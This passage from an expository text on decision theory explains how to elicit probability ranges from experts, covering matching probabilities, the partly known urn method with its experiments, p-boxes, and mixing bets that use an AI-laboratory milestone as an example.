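Reporting exactly 40% gives her a better chance in both cases and is worth $1.33 more on average. She would therefore hide her range under the unanimity rule. She would also hide it under the maxmin model, which would lead her to report exactly 50%. The impossibility result applies to her because averaging over the draw leaves one number for each outcome. Randomising the score works only if the forecaster adopts the agency's weights. That may be reasonable for a machine-learning system whose designers can build the weights in, but it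 is less reasonable for a human expert who has her own attitude to ambiguity.

Like an ordinary score, the randomised one also requires the agency to observe the outcome before it can pay the forecaster.

### How matching probabilities mix range and attitude

An experimenter can let the expert choose between bets in her own way instead of telling her how to combine her priors, but her attitude to ambiguity then affects her answers. Abdellaoui and colleagues give an example with a bag of 100 green and yellow chips. The expert has seen four chips drawn with replacement, one of them green. Her matching probability, the chance of winning that makes a lottery as attractive to her as a bet on the next chip's colour, is 66% for yellow and 26% for green.

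Let L and U be her lower and upper probabilities for yellow. Her range for green then runs from 1 − U to 1 − L. Under the alpha-maxmin model, her two matching probabilities are

m(yellow) = αL + (1 − α)U = 0.66

m(green) = α(1 − U) + (1 − α)(1 − L) = 0.26.

There are two equations and three unknowns, L, U and α. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes α:

m(yellow) − m(green) = L + U − 1.

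The midpoint of her range is therefore (1 + 0.66 − 0.26)/2 = 70%, whatever her attitude to ambiguity. Adding the equations gives

m(yellow) + m(green) = 1 − (2α − 1)(U − L).

The sum falls short of 1 by 0.08, which is the width of her range multiplied by 2α − 1. The experimenter knows only the product, and many combinations of width and attitude fit it:

| Ambiguity attitude (α) | Range for yellow | Width |
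|---|---|---|
| 0.567 | 40% to 100% | 60 points |
| 0.6 | 50% to 90% | 40 points |
| 0.75 | 62% to 78% | 16 points |
| 0.9 | 65% to 75% | 10 points |
| 1 | 66% to 74% | 8 points |

An expert who knows very little about the bag but is only slightly averse to ambiguity thus makes the same choices as one who has a fairly precise opinion and is very averse to it. At α = 0.5 the two matching probabilities sum to 1 however wide the range is, so a sum of 1 does not prove that an expert has a single probability. For example, an expert with a range of 20% to 60% would have matching probabilities of 40% and 60%, the same as those of a colleague who is certain that the probability is 40%.

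An experimenter can still use the sum to compare one expert's ranges for different events. If the expert's attitude to ambiguity stays the same and α is above 0.5, a sum of 0.92 for one bag and 0.96 for another means that her range for the first bag is twice as wide. The experimenter cannot use the sums to tell which of two experts has the wider range without knowing that they share the same attitude.

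Adding more bets of the same kind does not solve the problem, because each new event adds two equations but also two unknowns, its lower and upper probabilities. Changing the prize does not help either, since its utility cancels out of every comparison. Abdellaoui and colleagues say that earlier methods usually avoid this problem by assuming that a single probability underlies the expert's range, and object that this assumption is least plausible in the situations where ranges matter most.

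Asking an expert for buying and selling prices may not reveal her range. Suppose the experimenter asks for the highest price at which she would buy a bet that pays $1 if the event occurs, and the lowest price at which she would sell one. If her range is 20% to 60% and she trades only when all her priors favour it, she will buy at up to 20 cents and sell at 60 cents or more. But she may do better to quote other prices. Schervish and colleagues consider an opponent who already knows whether the event has occurred and can choose which side of the bet to take. Against this opponent, her only safe prices are $0 to buy and $1 to sell, the same prices an honest expert would quote if she knew nothing about the event.

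Abdellaoui and colleagues still compare bets, but they avoid measuring α by replacing the lottery with an urn whose probability range is known. The expert's attitude to ambiguity then affects both sides of the comparison equally.

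## Matching an expert's range to a partly known urn

Suppose an experimenter tells an expert that an urn holds 100 red and blue balls, at least 50 of them red and at least 10 blue, but says nothing about the colors of the other 40. The expert then knows only that the chance of drawing red is between 50% and 90%. Abdellaoui and colleagues use *partly known urns* like this one in place of lotteries with known odds.

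The bag of green and yellow chips shows why this helps. Experts with very different ranges for yellow can all have matching probabilities of 66% for yellow and 26% for green, so lotteries cannot tell them apart. Now let three of them choose between yellow from the bag and red from the urn, and then between green from the bag and blue from the urn, always for the same prize. With the utility of the prize set at 1, the alpha-maxmin model gives these values:

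| Ambiguity attitude (α) | Range for yellow | Yellow or red | Green or blue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.567 | 40% to 100% | 0.66 or 0.67 | 0.26 or 0.27 | the urn both times |
| 0.6 | 50% to 90% | 0.66 or 0.66 | 0.26 or 0.26 | indifferent both times |
| 0.9 | 65% to 75% | 0.66 or 0.54 | 0.26 or 0.14 | the bag both times |

All three experts dislike ambiguity. The expert with the widest range finds the urn less ambiguous than the bag, so she chooses the urn whichever colour she bets on. The expert with the narrowest range finds the urn more ambiguous and avoids it. The expert in the middle row finds the urn and the bag equally ambiguous, and the urn's range matches hers.

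### The two indifferences

In general, let the urn contain at least a share r of red balls and at least a share b of blue ones, where r + b is no more than 1. The range for red runs from r to 1 − b, and the range for blue from b to 1 − r. The experimenter looks for the urn at which the expert is indifferent twice over:

- between betting on the event and betting on red
- between betting against the event and betting on blue

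The range for red in that urn is her *matching range* for the event. If L and U are her lower and upper probabilities, the two indifferences mean that

αr + (1 − α)(1 − b) = αL + (1 − α)U

αb + (1 − α)(1 − r) = α(1 − U) + (1 − α)(1 − L).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r + (1 − b) = L + U, so the urn's range has the same midpoint as hers. Adding them gives

(2α − 1) × (width of the urn's range) = (2α − 1) × (width of her range).

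When she compared the event with lotteries, the factor 2α − 1 prevented the experimenter from finding the width of her range. In the urn comparison, it appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the widths are equal too, and r = L and 1 − b = U. The experimenter does not need to know α, provided it is the same for urns as for events.

The exception is an α of exactly one half, where both sides are zero whatever the widths. An expert with a range of 20% to 60% and an α of 0.5 is indifferent in both comparisons whether the urn has a range of 20% to 60%, exactly 40 red balls, or a range of 0% to 80%.

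Brian Hill introduced the idea of comparing events with objectively given ranges. He wanted to separate α from the set of priors, which choices among ordinary bets cannot do. In *Beyond uncertainty aversion* (2023), he proved that a person's choices uniquely determine both once she can also choose options with given ranges, except that the set of priors stays undetermined when α is one half. Bets on the urns are enough to find α. A bet on red from an urn she knows nothing about is as good to her as a 1 − α chance of the prize, so if she finds it exactly as good as a 30% chance, her α is 0.7.

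Earlier solutions had to restrict the set of priors. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant, for example, assumed that the set mixes one distribution with all possible distributions in a fixed proportion, so every uncertain event has a range of the same width. Hill needs no such restriction, but he assumes that a person's attitude to imprecision is consistent. If someone prefers a known lottery both to a bet on an event and to the corresponding bet against it, she evidently dislikes imprecision, so she must not also prefer a wholly unknown urn to both bets. With this assumption and some more standard ones, Hill shows that a matching urn always exists.

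### Closing in with pairs of choices

People cannot simply name their matching urn, so Abdellaoui and colleagues find it in two steps. In the first step, the expert sees a series of urns and makes two choices for each. One choice is between betting on the event and betting on red, and the other is between betting against the event and betting on blue.

Take the expert with a range of 20% to 60% for the laboratory milestone and an α of 0.75. A bet on the milestone is worth 0.30 to her and a bet against it 0.50. The experimenter sees only the last column of this table:

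| Balls she is sure of | Range for red | Value of red | Value of blue | Her choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 red, 60 blue | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | red, blue |
| 10 red, 30 blue | 10% to 70% | 0.25 | 0.45 | milestone, against milestone |
| 30 red, 50 blue | 30% to 50% | 0.35 | 0.55 | red, blue |
| 20 red, 50 blue | 20% to 50% | 0.28 | 0.58 | milestone, blue |
| 20 red, 40 blue | 20% to 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 | indifferent, indifferent |

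If she takes the urn both times and α is above one half, her range must contain the urn's. Suppose the urn's range started below hers. Red would then have a worse worst case than the milestone, and because she gives worst cases more weight, she would choose red only if its best case were better by a larger margin. But a higher best case for red means a lower worst case for blue. Compared with a bet against the milestone, blue's worst case would then be worse by more than its best case was better, so she would bet against the milestone instead. A similar argument shows that the urn's range cannot end above hers. By the same reasoning, if she takes the event both times, her range lies inside the urn's.

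Her answers about the first three urns therefore put her lower probability between 10% and 30% and her upper probability between 50% and 70%. The experimenter picks the next urn within these limits, and each new pair of matching answers narrows them.

A mixed answer, like the one in the fourth row, is less informative because it does not bound either end of the expert's range. It shows only that the urn has too few guaranteed red balls and too many guaranteed blue ones, which rules out that urn and any other with at most as many guaranteed red balls and at least as many guaranteed blue ones. The experimenter then varies the urn along a single line, halving the remaining segment each time, until the expert again gives the same kind of answer twice. If this never happens, the search moves towards urns with known proportions, so any error tends to make her look more precise than she is.

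In Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiments, the search stopped when it had located the range to within 15 percentage points, or to within 5 if the answers indicated a single probability. It also stopped after twelve urns, or 24 choices, even if it had not reached that precision.

### The list that decides payment

These choices are used only to fill in a form. The expert then checks the form, and it alone determines what she can win. For a single probability, the form would be a list of lotteries with one switching point. A range has two ends, so Abdellaoui and colleagues use two lists joined at the range she reports.

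Suppose the form shows 20% to 60%, which corresponds to an urn with at least 20 red and at least 40 blue balls. One list compares a bet on the milestone with a bet on red. All its urns have at least 40 blue balls, and the guaranteed number of red balls rises from 0 to 60. The form gives the expert the bet on the milestone for urns with fewer than 20 guaranteed red balls, and the bet on red for the rest. The other list compares a bet against the milestone with a bet on blue. All its urns have at least 20 red balls, the guaranteed number of blue balls rises from 0 to 80, and she switches to blue at 40.

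The screen shows both lists on one slider with two cursors. Moving the red cursor changes the number of guaranteed red balls while the blue number stays fixed, and the screen highlights the bet the form assigns the expert for each urn. If she disagrees, she clicks on the other bet and the switching point moves. She then does the same with the blue cursor, one ball at a time. She must move both cursors and confirm the choices before continuing.

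To determine her payment, a computer randomly picks one of the forms she has confirmed, then one of the two colours, then one urn from that colour's list. If the urn has 12 guaranteed red balls, for example, she holds the bet on the milestone. If it has 35, she holds a bet on red. She then builds the urn herself by counting out the guaranteed balls and taking the rest from another urn whose composition she does not know, and she draws a ball from the urn she has built. In the experiments, a winning bet paid €20 and a losing bet paid nothing, on top of a flat €10.

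These lists are easier to answer than the first step because the urns on each one differ in only one way. When the number of guaranteed blue balls is constant, each extra guaranteed red ball improves red's worst case and leaves its best case at 60%. Anyone who cares at all about the worst case wants more guaranteed red balls, so she switches only once. If an urn had a lower worst case and a higher best case than the event, her choice would also depend on α, and the experimenter could not infer her choice from her range.

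### What the guarantee covers

Abdellaoui and colleagues prove that the mechanism is incentive compatible "in the sense of weak dominance". If the expert reports anything other than a matching range, then for at least one urn on the two lists she would get a bet she likes less than the alternative.

This guarantee is weaker than the one in Karni's mechanism. The rows in his list don't depend on the expert's report, so a false report can only give her a worse option in some row. Here her report also determines which urns are on the lists, since the number of guaranteed blue balls she reports applies to every urn on the red list. The guarantee applies to each list separately and does not compare a truthful report with a false one that would have produced different lists, so an expert who considers both lists together may gain by misreporting. The slider makes this connection hard to notice,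 as Abdellaoui and colleagues intended.

The urn method is consistent with the theorem that no continuous, strictly proper score exists for ranges, because the theorem concerns scores that assign one number to each report and outcome. Under the urn method, the expert's chance of winning also depends on balls whose colour she does not know. The method's guarantee also applies to each of her choices separately and does not rank whole reports.

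The parts of the method make different demands on the expert:

| Result | What it requires under the alpha-maxmin model |
|---|---|
| Her own range is a matching range | the same α for urns and events |
| No other range is a matching range | α is not one half |
| The pairs of choices lead towards her range | α is above one half |
| Only a matching range gives her a bet she would choose for every urn on both lists | α is above zero, and she considers each list in isolation |

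If α is below one half, the first step searches in the wrong direction. Suppose the laboratory expert has an α of 0.25, so a bet on the milestone is worth 0.50 to her and a bet against it 0.70. Offered an urn with 40 red and 60 blue balls, she prefers betting on the milestone to betting on red, and betting against the milestone to betting on blue. The experimenter would conclude that her range lies inside the urn's, and therefore that her probability is exactly 40%.

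Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that such a person can still correct the form in the second step, which does not need α to be above one half. In this example, though, she would have little reason to. Every urn on the red list has at least 60 blue balls, so red is never worth more than 0.40 and she prefers the milestone throughout. The form already gives her the milestone for every urn but the last, and the blue list needs no correction. She could easily confirm a probability of 40% without noticing anything wrong.

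An expert whose α is only slightly above one half has a milder version of this difficulty. Suppose her α is 0.6, her range is 20% to 60%, and the form shows 10% to 70%. If she corrects the red list and then the blue one, she gets about 13% to 64%. A second pass through both gives 17% to 62%. Each pass removes only part of the error, because each correction is right for the list she is looking at but depends on the error that remains in the other.

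How much this matters depends on how common such attitudes are. In the one test where Abdellaoui and colleagues could estimate α, it was above one half for more than three quarters of their subjects. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014) found a more even spread in choices among lotteries with partly specified odds. The alpha-maxmin model fitted the choices of 120 of their 203 participants. They classed 48% of these 120 as averse to ambiguity, 30% as neutral and 22% as seeking it. By those figures, the first step would suit fewer than half of the people the model describes.

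### Other ways of valuing a range

The second step works without the alpha-maxmin formula if the expert values a bet by a continuous rule that depends only on the lower and upper probabilities of winning. The bet's value must never fall when either probability rises, and must always rise when the lower one does. If she applies the same rule to urns and events, an urn with her own range is as good as the event in both comparisons. Her true range therefore always matches, and the remaining question is whether another range could also match.

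One such rule allows for *probability weighting*, the tendency to treat a known chance as larger or smaller than it is. Many people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. The expert then values a bet at

[α × w(lower probability) + (1 − α) × w(upper probability)] × u(z),

where w is her weighting function. If w is a straight line except at 0% and 100%, as economists often assume, the matching range is unique whenever α is not one half. For curved functions there is no general proof. Abdellaoui and colleagues drew the indifference curves for one popular function, using weights from an earlier study of bets on Paris temperatures and an α of 0.8. They found that there is typically only one matching range. Where there are more, there are only two, and one of them lies close to the edge of the possible ranges.

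Under another rule, the expert shrinks her range towards some central point before she uses it. If she halves the range of 20% to 60% around its midpoint, she decides as if it were 30% to 50%. The method still recovers her original range, because she shrinks the urn's range in the same way and so the matching urn also has a range of 20% to 60%. With an α of 0.75, she now values the bet on the milestone at 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.35, as would an expert who shrinks nothing and has an α of 0.625. Shrinking around the midpoint thus only moves α closer to one half, and α reaches one half only if the range shrinks to a point.

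The method also works for people who minimise the largest regret they could expect under any of their priors. As long as the urn is unconnected to the event, they choose between the two as they would under the maxmin model.

It does not carry over to the unanimity rule. An expert who follows that rule and has a range of 20% to 60% cannot rank a bet on the milestone against a bet on red from an urn whose range overlaps hers, such as 10% to 30%, 30% to 50% or 50% to 90%. The search may therefore not end at her range.

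### From ranges to a band of curves

The same procedure can measure an expert's opinion about a quantity, such as the date of the laboratory milestone. The experimenter elicits a matching range for each of several thresholds, such as "by 2030" and "by 2035". The lower and upper ends of these ranges trace the two edges of the expert's band of cumulative curves. Abdellaoui and colleagues used four thresholds for temperatures and five for examination marks.

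Each threshold needs its own search and then its own form, so five thresholds can require up to 120 choices in the searches alone. The payment rule also doesn't ensure that the answers are consistent with each other. An expert could report a lower probability for "by 2035" than for "by 2030", although the first event includes the second. For the examination marks, Abdellaoui and colleagues added a final screen that showed each subject all her ranges on one graph and let her revise any of them.

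Statisticians call such a band a *p-box*, short for probability box. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) derives one from a set of priors by taking, for every value r, the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is at most r. Someone who has only the band must work back from it to the priors. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) proves that the band corresponds to all the distributions whose cumulative curves stay within it. *A complete characterization of normal cones and extreme points for p-boxes* (2022) notes that these distributions always include the original set. They may also include many that the expert would reject.

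Suppose she is torn between two views of the date, and her set of priors consists of these two distributions and all mixtures of them:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | From 2031 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast view | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Slow view | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Her range | 10% to 50% | 20% to 60% | exactly 10% |
| What the band implies | 10% to 50% | 20% to 60% | 0% to 50% |

She is quite sure that the chance of the milestone falling between 2031 and 2035 is 10%, whichever view is right. The band doesn't capture this, because it also allows two curves she doesn't believe, one that rises from 10% in 2030 to 60% by 2035 and another that stays at 50% throughout. If a decision depends on whether the milestone falls in those years, the experimenter needs to elicit a separate matching range for that event.

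Even a probability range for every possible event can leave out part of what an expert believes. Hill imagines an economist who puts the probability that vaccine protection will last long at 20% to 80%. If it does, she puts the chance of a good economy at 70% to 90%, and otherwise at 30% to 60%. She is offered a bet in which she wins 1 if protection lasts and the economy is good, loses 1 if protection lasts and the economy is bad, and neither wins nor loses if protection is short. The bet is favourable under every one of her priors, since a good economy is at least 70% likely if protection lasts. With an α of 0.9 and a utility equal to the money, it is worth 0.136 to her.

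Someone who knew only her ranges for events would calculate a worst-case value of −0.02 for the bet and expect her to refuse it. That calculation combines her lowest probability for "long protection and a good economy", 14%, with her highest for "long protection and a bad economy", 24%. The 14% comes from a prior on which protection probably fails and the 24% from one on which it probably lasts, so no single prior gives both figures. The ranges leave out which probabilities go together, and this is much of what an expert knows when she is surer of the answer to the conditional question than of whether the condition holds.

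Hill's theorem identifies the whole set of priors, but only if the experimenter also knows how the expert ranks options with more than two prizes, such as the economist's bet. Abdellaoui and colleagues elicit only probability ranges for events, which they consider sufficient for many applications and easier to communicate than a set of distributions.

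## Laboratory tests of the urn method

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the urn method on 233 students in and around Paris. Each student came for an individual interview of about an hour, watched a video of the instructions, answered comprehension questions and practised on an event that did not count. Another 31 people, about 12% of those who came, failed the comprehension check and left with a flat payment. The rest received €10 and played for €20 more.

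| Subjects | Failed the check | Event | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 19 | the next chip from a bag is green | 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws |
| 80 | 12 | the lowest temperature on a random day was at most t | living in Paris, for Paris; general knowledge, for Sydney |
| 52 | 0 | a random candidate's exam mark was at most t | having sat the same exams |

Every bet could pay out before the student went home, because the chips were in the room and the temperatures and marks were already on record.

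### Bags of chips

Only in the chip experiment did the experimenters control how much the subjects knew. Each subject went through the urn procedure for three bags of green and yellow chips like the one described earlier. For three others she simply set the two ends of a range on a slider, with no money at stake. The medians, from the paper's online appendix, were:

| Draws seen | Green among them | Bayesian answer | Lower and upper probability (bets) | Width (bets) | Width (stated) |
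|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 18% and 80% | 64 points | 50 points |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 26% and 74% | 48 points | 50 points |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 45% and 55% | 10 points | 50 points |
| 4 | 1 | 33% | 18% and 65% | 48 points | 50 points |
| 20 | 5 | 27% | 18% and 62% | 33 points | 50 points |
| 100 | 25 | 25% | 20% and 30% | 10 points | 27 points |

The ranges inferred from bets narrowed as the sample grew. When half the sample was green, the median width fell from 64 points after four draws to 10 points after a hundred. Both medians come from the same 51 people, 49 of whom had a wider range for the smaller sample. When a quarter of the sample was green, the same was true of 45 of 50 people.

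The Bayesian answer in the table is the probability someone would reach by starting with every mix of colours equally likely and updating on the draws. It fell inside 80% of the ranges, and the rest missed it by less than six points on average. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a very wide range contains almost any answer. Also, for the bags with half the sample green, a subject who ignored the draws and treated the two colours alike would also have had a range around 50%.

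The results are less impressive for the bags with a quarter of the sample green, which are a harder test. After 20 draws, five of them green, the median range was centred on 46%, far above the Bayesian 27%. The centre came down to 25% only after 100 draws. Perhaps the subjects gave small samples little weight or drifted towards the middle of the scale. The urn method probably didn't cause the high centre, since the stated ranges for the same bag had a median centre of 44%.

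Nearly all subjects showed some imprecision. The average width of their ranges was above zero for 99 of the 101 subjects in the chip experiment, 79 of the 80 who judged temperatures and all 52 who judged exam marks. A single range with any width puts a subject in this count, so it is weak evidence of how common ranges were. Ranges were still common by a stricter count in the chip experiment, where 74 subjects gave a range rather than a single probability for each of their three bags.

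The procedure might have produced some of this width, because the search stops before it has located a range exactly, and a subject with a single probability may have to correct the form. In the chip experiment, the search never arrived at a single probability, and all 33 answers of that kind came from subjects who changed the form afterwards. Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore recalculated the widths, counting a range's width as zero if the subject had left the range unchanged and further searching might have narrowed it to a single probability. The mean widths fell by at most one point. Subjects were also quite willing to make corrections, changing more than half of the forms across the three experiments.

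### Temperatures and exam marks

The temperature experiment gave the weakest results. Subjects judged the temperature in Paris and Sydney on a random day between November and March. Abdellaoui and colleagues expected wider ranges for Sydney, which subjects knew less well. The average width was 30 points for Sydney and 26 for Paris, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). Only 45 of the 80 subjects had wider ranges for Sydney.

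Many answers also contradicted each other, because one end of the range fell as the threshold rose. The four thresholds for each city make six pairs to compare. For Paris, the typical subject had about one pair in the wrong order at each end of the range. For Sydney, the typical subject had about two in the wrong order at the lower end, where roughly a quarter of subjects gave probabilities that fell more often than they rose. The same subjects made about as many ordering errors for Paris when they gave single matching probabilities, so the problem is not limited to ranges.

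The students who judged exam marks made almost no such errors. They could revise their ranges on the final graph, and at each end of the range at least three quarters of them finished with a perfect order. They also knew their subject much better than the temperature group did, so the graph may not fully explain the difference. But it is easy to add, and worth including when eliciting a band of curves for a date.

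The two exams were mathematics and "contraction", a summary of a philosophical or literary text, whose marking students regard as less predictable. Ranges were wider for the summary, at 15 points on average against 11 for mathematics, and this difference was statistically significant. The true shares of candidates at or below each mark make an interesting comparison with the subjects' median lower and upper probabilities:

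| Mark at most | Maths: true share | Maths: median ends | Summary: true share | Summary: median ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 4% and 8% | 3% | 11% and 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 12% and 20% | 15% | 20% and 34% |
| 12 | 2% | 20% and 32% | 33% | 32% and 50% |
| 15 | 21% | 38% and 52% | 68% | 56% and 77% |
| 17 | 60% | 64% and 78% | 86% | 74% and 86% |

The subjects were more precise about mathematics marks but less accurate. They greatly overestimated how common low marks were, and the true share was below the median lower probability at all five thresholds. The payment gives subjects a reason to report their ranges honestly, but it can't make those ranges correct. Subjects also overestimated the chance of a minimum temperature of −2°C or less in Paris. The true chance was close to 10%, while the median lower probability was 29%.

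Some simpler methods assume that the probability range is equally wide for every uncertain event. Abdellaoui and colleagues could reject this assumption for both exams, but not for either city. In mathematics, the average width grew from about 7 points for a mark of at most 7 to about 15 points for a mark of at most 17.

### Estimating the attitude to ambiguity

Once the urn method has supplied the width of a range, the ambiguity attitude α follows from the earlier formula. If the matching probabilities of an event and its complement fall short of 1 by some amount, then

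α = ½ × (1 + shortfall / width).

The subjects in the temperature experiment gave matching probabilities for the Paris events as well as ranges. Their average shortfall was about 0.16 and their average width about 0.25, which gives an α of 0.82. When α was calculated separately for each subject, the median was 0.80, close to the 0.75 used in the earlier examples.

This estimate depends on the ranges being right, and the search can go wrong for subjects whose α is below one half. If it leaves such a subject with a single probability, the range has zero width and her α cannot be calculated from it. The matching probabilities provide a check that does not use the partly known urns. They add up to less than 1 only if α is above one half, and by that test too, α was above one half for more than three quarters of the subjects. This check supports the direction of the result better than the exact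 figure of 0.80, which comes from 80 students thinking about the weather in one city.

### Chosen and stated ranges

The urns are needed only if the ranges people state differ from the ranges their bets reveal. After 4 or 20 draws, stated ranges and ranges inferred from bets had similar average widths, and the differences were not statistically significant. After 100 draws, stated ranges were more than twice as wide on average. Their mean width was 34 points, compared with 15 for ranges inferred from bets, when half the sample was green, and 39 points compared with 16 when a quarter was.

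Carelessness probably explains part of the gap. For each of the six bags, at least a quarter of the stated ranges gave 100% as the upper probability that the next chip would be green. But every sample included yellow chips, so no bag could be entirely green. Among the ranges inferred from bets, an upper probability of 100% occurred for only one bag. Some subjects may have misunderstood the slider or not bothered with it, which is less likely in a long interview with an expert.

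The two methods agree much less about individuals. The rank correlation between subjects' average widths under the two methods was 0.23. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated ranges do "fairly well" at identifying the more imprecise subjects. That seems generous, since one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. No subject used both methods on the same bag, which may have lowered the correlation. Still, this much noise is acceptable in a survey of thousands that compares group averages, but probably not in a study of ten experts in which each range matters.

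### Single, distant events

No one in these experiments judged a single event years away. A random winter day or a random exam candidate comes from a large group with known records, so a subject can ask herself how often such things happen. An expert judging whether AI systems will run a laboratory unaided by 2035 has no such group. An experimenter also can't run the tests that made the chip results convincing, because he can't give her four pieces of evidence and then a hundred, and he has no Bayesian answer to compare with hers.

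The experiments show that people can complete the procedure and that their ranges respond in the right way to simple evidence. The results for Sydney are a reason for caution, because answers were least consistent where the subjects knew least. No one went through the urn procedure twice for the same event, so it is unclear how much a person's range would change from one day to the next. Abdellaoui and colleagues think the method is promising for experts, who are few and can spend more time on each question, but they have not tested it with experts.

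Researchers have also studied distant events outside the laboratory, asking people to state ranges without payment. In a survey that Abdellaoui and colleagues cite, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari asked more than a thousand older Americans for the chance that they would one day develop dementia. Respondents first gave a single percentage, and those who said they had rounded or approximated could then replace it with an exact figure or a range. Nearly half had an imprecise probability, and the median width of their ranges was 20 percentage points. That share is smaller than in the laboratory, but the survey offered a range only as a follow-up, while the urn procedure tests for one from the start.

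The survey also found that fewer respondents had imprecise probabilities when they were given more information. When asked whether they would buy long-term care insurance, 42% had imprecise probabilities. The share fell to 25% when they were told to assume that they would never develop dementia, and to 17% when they were told to assume that they would. Single numbers were a poor guide to respondents' ranges. Of those who gave a number first and then a range, 31% gave a range that excluded their number.

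The climate study by Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, is closer to the case of the AI expert. They collected probability ranges from 43 scientists for major changes in five systems, including the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic overturning circulation. Kriegler and Hall (2006) report in *Imprecise probabilities of triggering tipping points in the earth system* that they explained probability to the experts in terms of bets and asked for the chance of each change under low, medium and high warming. A climate model supplied the chances of the warming itself, so a specialist on ice did not have to guess future temperatures. Questions about AI could be split up in the same way, for example by asking about a milestone under different assumptions about future computing power.

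Wide ranges can still be useful if they all lie on the same side of a threshold that matters. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, almost all the experts thought the Greenland ice sheet would have a more than 50% chance of melting completely if warming exceeded 4°C. They disagreed more about the West Antarctic ice sheet.

It is hard to say how wide the climate experts' ranges would have been with real bets. Their evidence was thin, and the chip experiment found little difference between stated and chosen widths when evidence was thin. But Kriegler and Hall had asked the experts not to make their ranges too narrow, so some of the width may reflect that request.

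## Reading a range from how an expert hedges

The urn method needs a supply of partly known urns and up to 24 choices for each event. Schmidt (2025), in *Eliciting Ambiguity with Mixing Bets*, uses only the event and a random number. The expert divides a stake between a bet on the event and a bet against it, and repeats this at different odds. The odds at which she bets on both sides indicate her probability range.

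### Dividing a stake

The expert bets with lottery tickets for a fixed prize. At each threshold t between 0% and 100%, she puts a share m of her tickets on the event and the rest against it. Her chance of winning the prize is m(1 − t) if the event occurs and (1 − m)t if it does not. As the threshold rises, a bet on the event therefore gives a smaller chance of winning and a bet against it gives a larger one. As in Karni's mechanism, her attitude to risk does not matter.

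If she gives the event a probability of p, her overall chance of winning is

m(1 − t)p + (1 − m)t(1 − p) = t(1 − p) + m(p − t).

Her chance rises with m when p is above t and falls with m when p is below t. An expert who maximises expected utility therefore puts everything on the event at thresholds below p and everything against it at thresholds above p. She is indifferent only when the threshold equals p.

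To see what a maxmin expert does, it helps to write the same chance as

t(1 − m) + p(m − t).

If she puts exactly a share t of her tickets on the event, the last term disappears and she wins with a chance of t(1 − t), whatever p is. This is a *full hedge*. If she puts more than t on the event, a low p hurts her, so she judges the bet by her lower probability. If she puts less than t on it, a high p hurts her, so she uses her upper probability. When the threshold t lies inside her range, moving tickets onto the event improves her worst case until m reaches t, because her upper probability is above t. Moving more makes it worse, because her lower probability is below t, so she stops at the full hedge. When t is below her range, every p in the range is above t and she puts everything on the event. When t is above her range, she puts everything against it.

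For a maxmin expert with a range of 20% to 50%, the worst-case chances of winning are:

| Threshold | Everything on the event | Full hedge | Everything against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **18%** | 9% | 5% |
| 30% | 14% | **21%** | 15% |
| 70% | 6% | 21% | **35%** |

A colleague whose probability is exactly 35% has no reason to hedge at the 30% threshold. Her chance of winning is 24.5% if she puts everything on the event, 21% if she hedges fully and 19.5% if she puts everything against it. Her chance with a hedge is always a weighted average of her chances with the two extremes, so hedging can't beat both. She might still hedge at the 35% threshold, where she is indifferent, but only there. Hedging at two or more thresholds is therefore the sign of a range.

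If the rules forbade hedging and the experimenter drew the threshold at random, the expert's reward would be the Brier score in another form. Letting her hedge within each bet reveals her range, as long as she considers each threshold by itself. Mixing bets need only one event, while the main alternative Schmidt discusses, the "belief hedges" of Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, combines matching probabilities for at least three mutually exclusive events.

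### An inner bound

An expert who gives some weight to the best case hedges less. Suppose her range is again 20% to 50%, and that she follows the alpha-maxmin model with α, the weight on the worst case, equal to 0.8. If she leans towards the event, 20% is her worst probability and 50% her best, so she decides as if the probability were 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. If she leans against it, the worst and best swap, so she decides as if the probability were 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%. She therefore behaves like a maxmin expert with a range of 26% to 44%, and hedges fully at thresholds between those figures.

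This *hedging zone* has the same midpoint as her range but is only 2α − 1 = 0.6 times as wide. The same factor appears with matching probabilities, and the zone contains the same information as they do. Its lower end is her matching probability for the event, and its upper end is 100% minus her matching probability for the complement. In the green and yellow chip example, the zone for yellow runs from 66% to 74%, whether the expert's range is 8 points wide or 60.

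An experimenter who takes the zone for the whole range thus underestimates the expert's imprecision. To find the full range, he needs α, which Schmidt suggests measuring with an artificial event about which the expert knows nothing. Her range for that event is 0% to 100%, so her hedging zone runs from 1 − α to α, or from 20% to 80% if her α is 0.8. Dividing the 18-point width of her zone for the real event by 0.6, the width of this zone, gives a range 30 points wide. Centred on 35%, it runs from 20% to 50%. This method assumes, as the urn method does, that her α is the same for artificial and natural events. It also assumes that she treats the artificial event as completely unknown.

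### Why the size of the prize matters

Under the alpha-maxmin model, a larger prize has no effect on the hedging zone. Schmidt also examines two models in which it does.

In *variational preferences*, the expert looks for the worst case but takes implausible priors less seriously. Each probability p in her range carries a penalty c(p), which is zero for at least one of them. For every way of dividing the tickets, she adds the penalty to the expected utility under p and takes the lowest total. A prior with a large penalty is then less likely to determine the worst case. If u is the utility of the prize, and c′(t) is the slope of the penalty at the threshold, she puts on the event a share of

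m = t − c′(t)/u,

as long as the threshold is in her range and this share is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the expert's range is 20% to 50%, and the penalty is 5(p − 0.35)², so that 35% is the most plausible figure. If u = 1, she hedges only at thresholds from about 28% to 39%, and at a threshold of 30% she puts 80% of her tickets on the event. If u = 5, she hedges throughout her range, and at 30% she puts 40% of her tickets on the event, much closer to the full hedge of 30%. Raising u increases the difference between winning and losing but leaves the penalties unchanged, so the worst case matters more.

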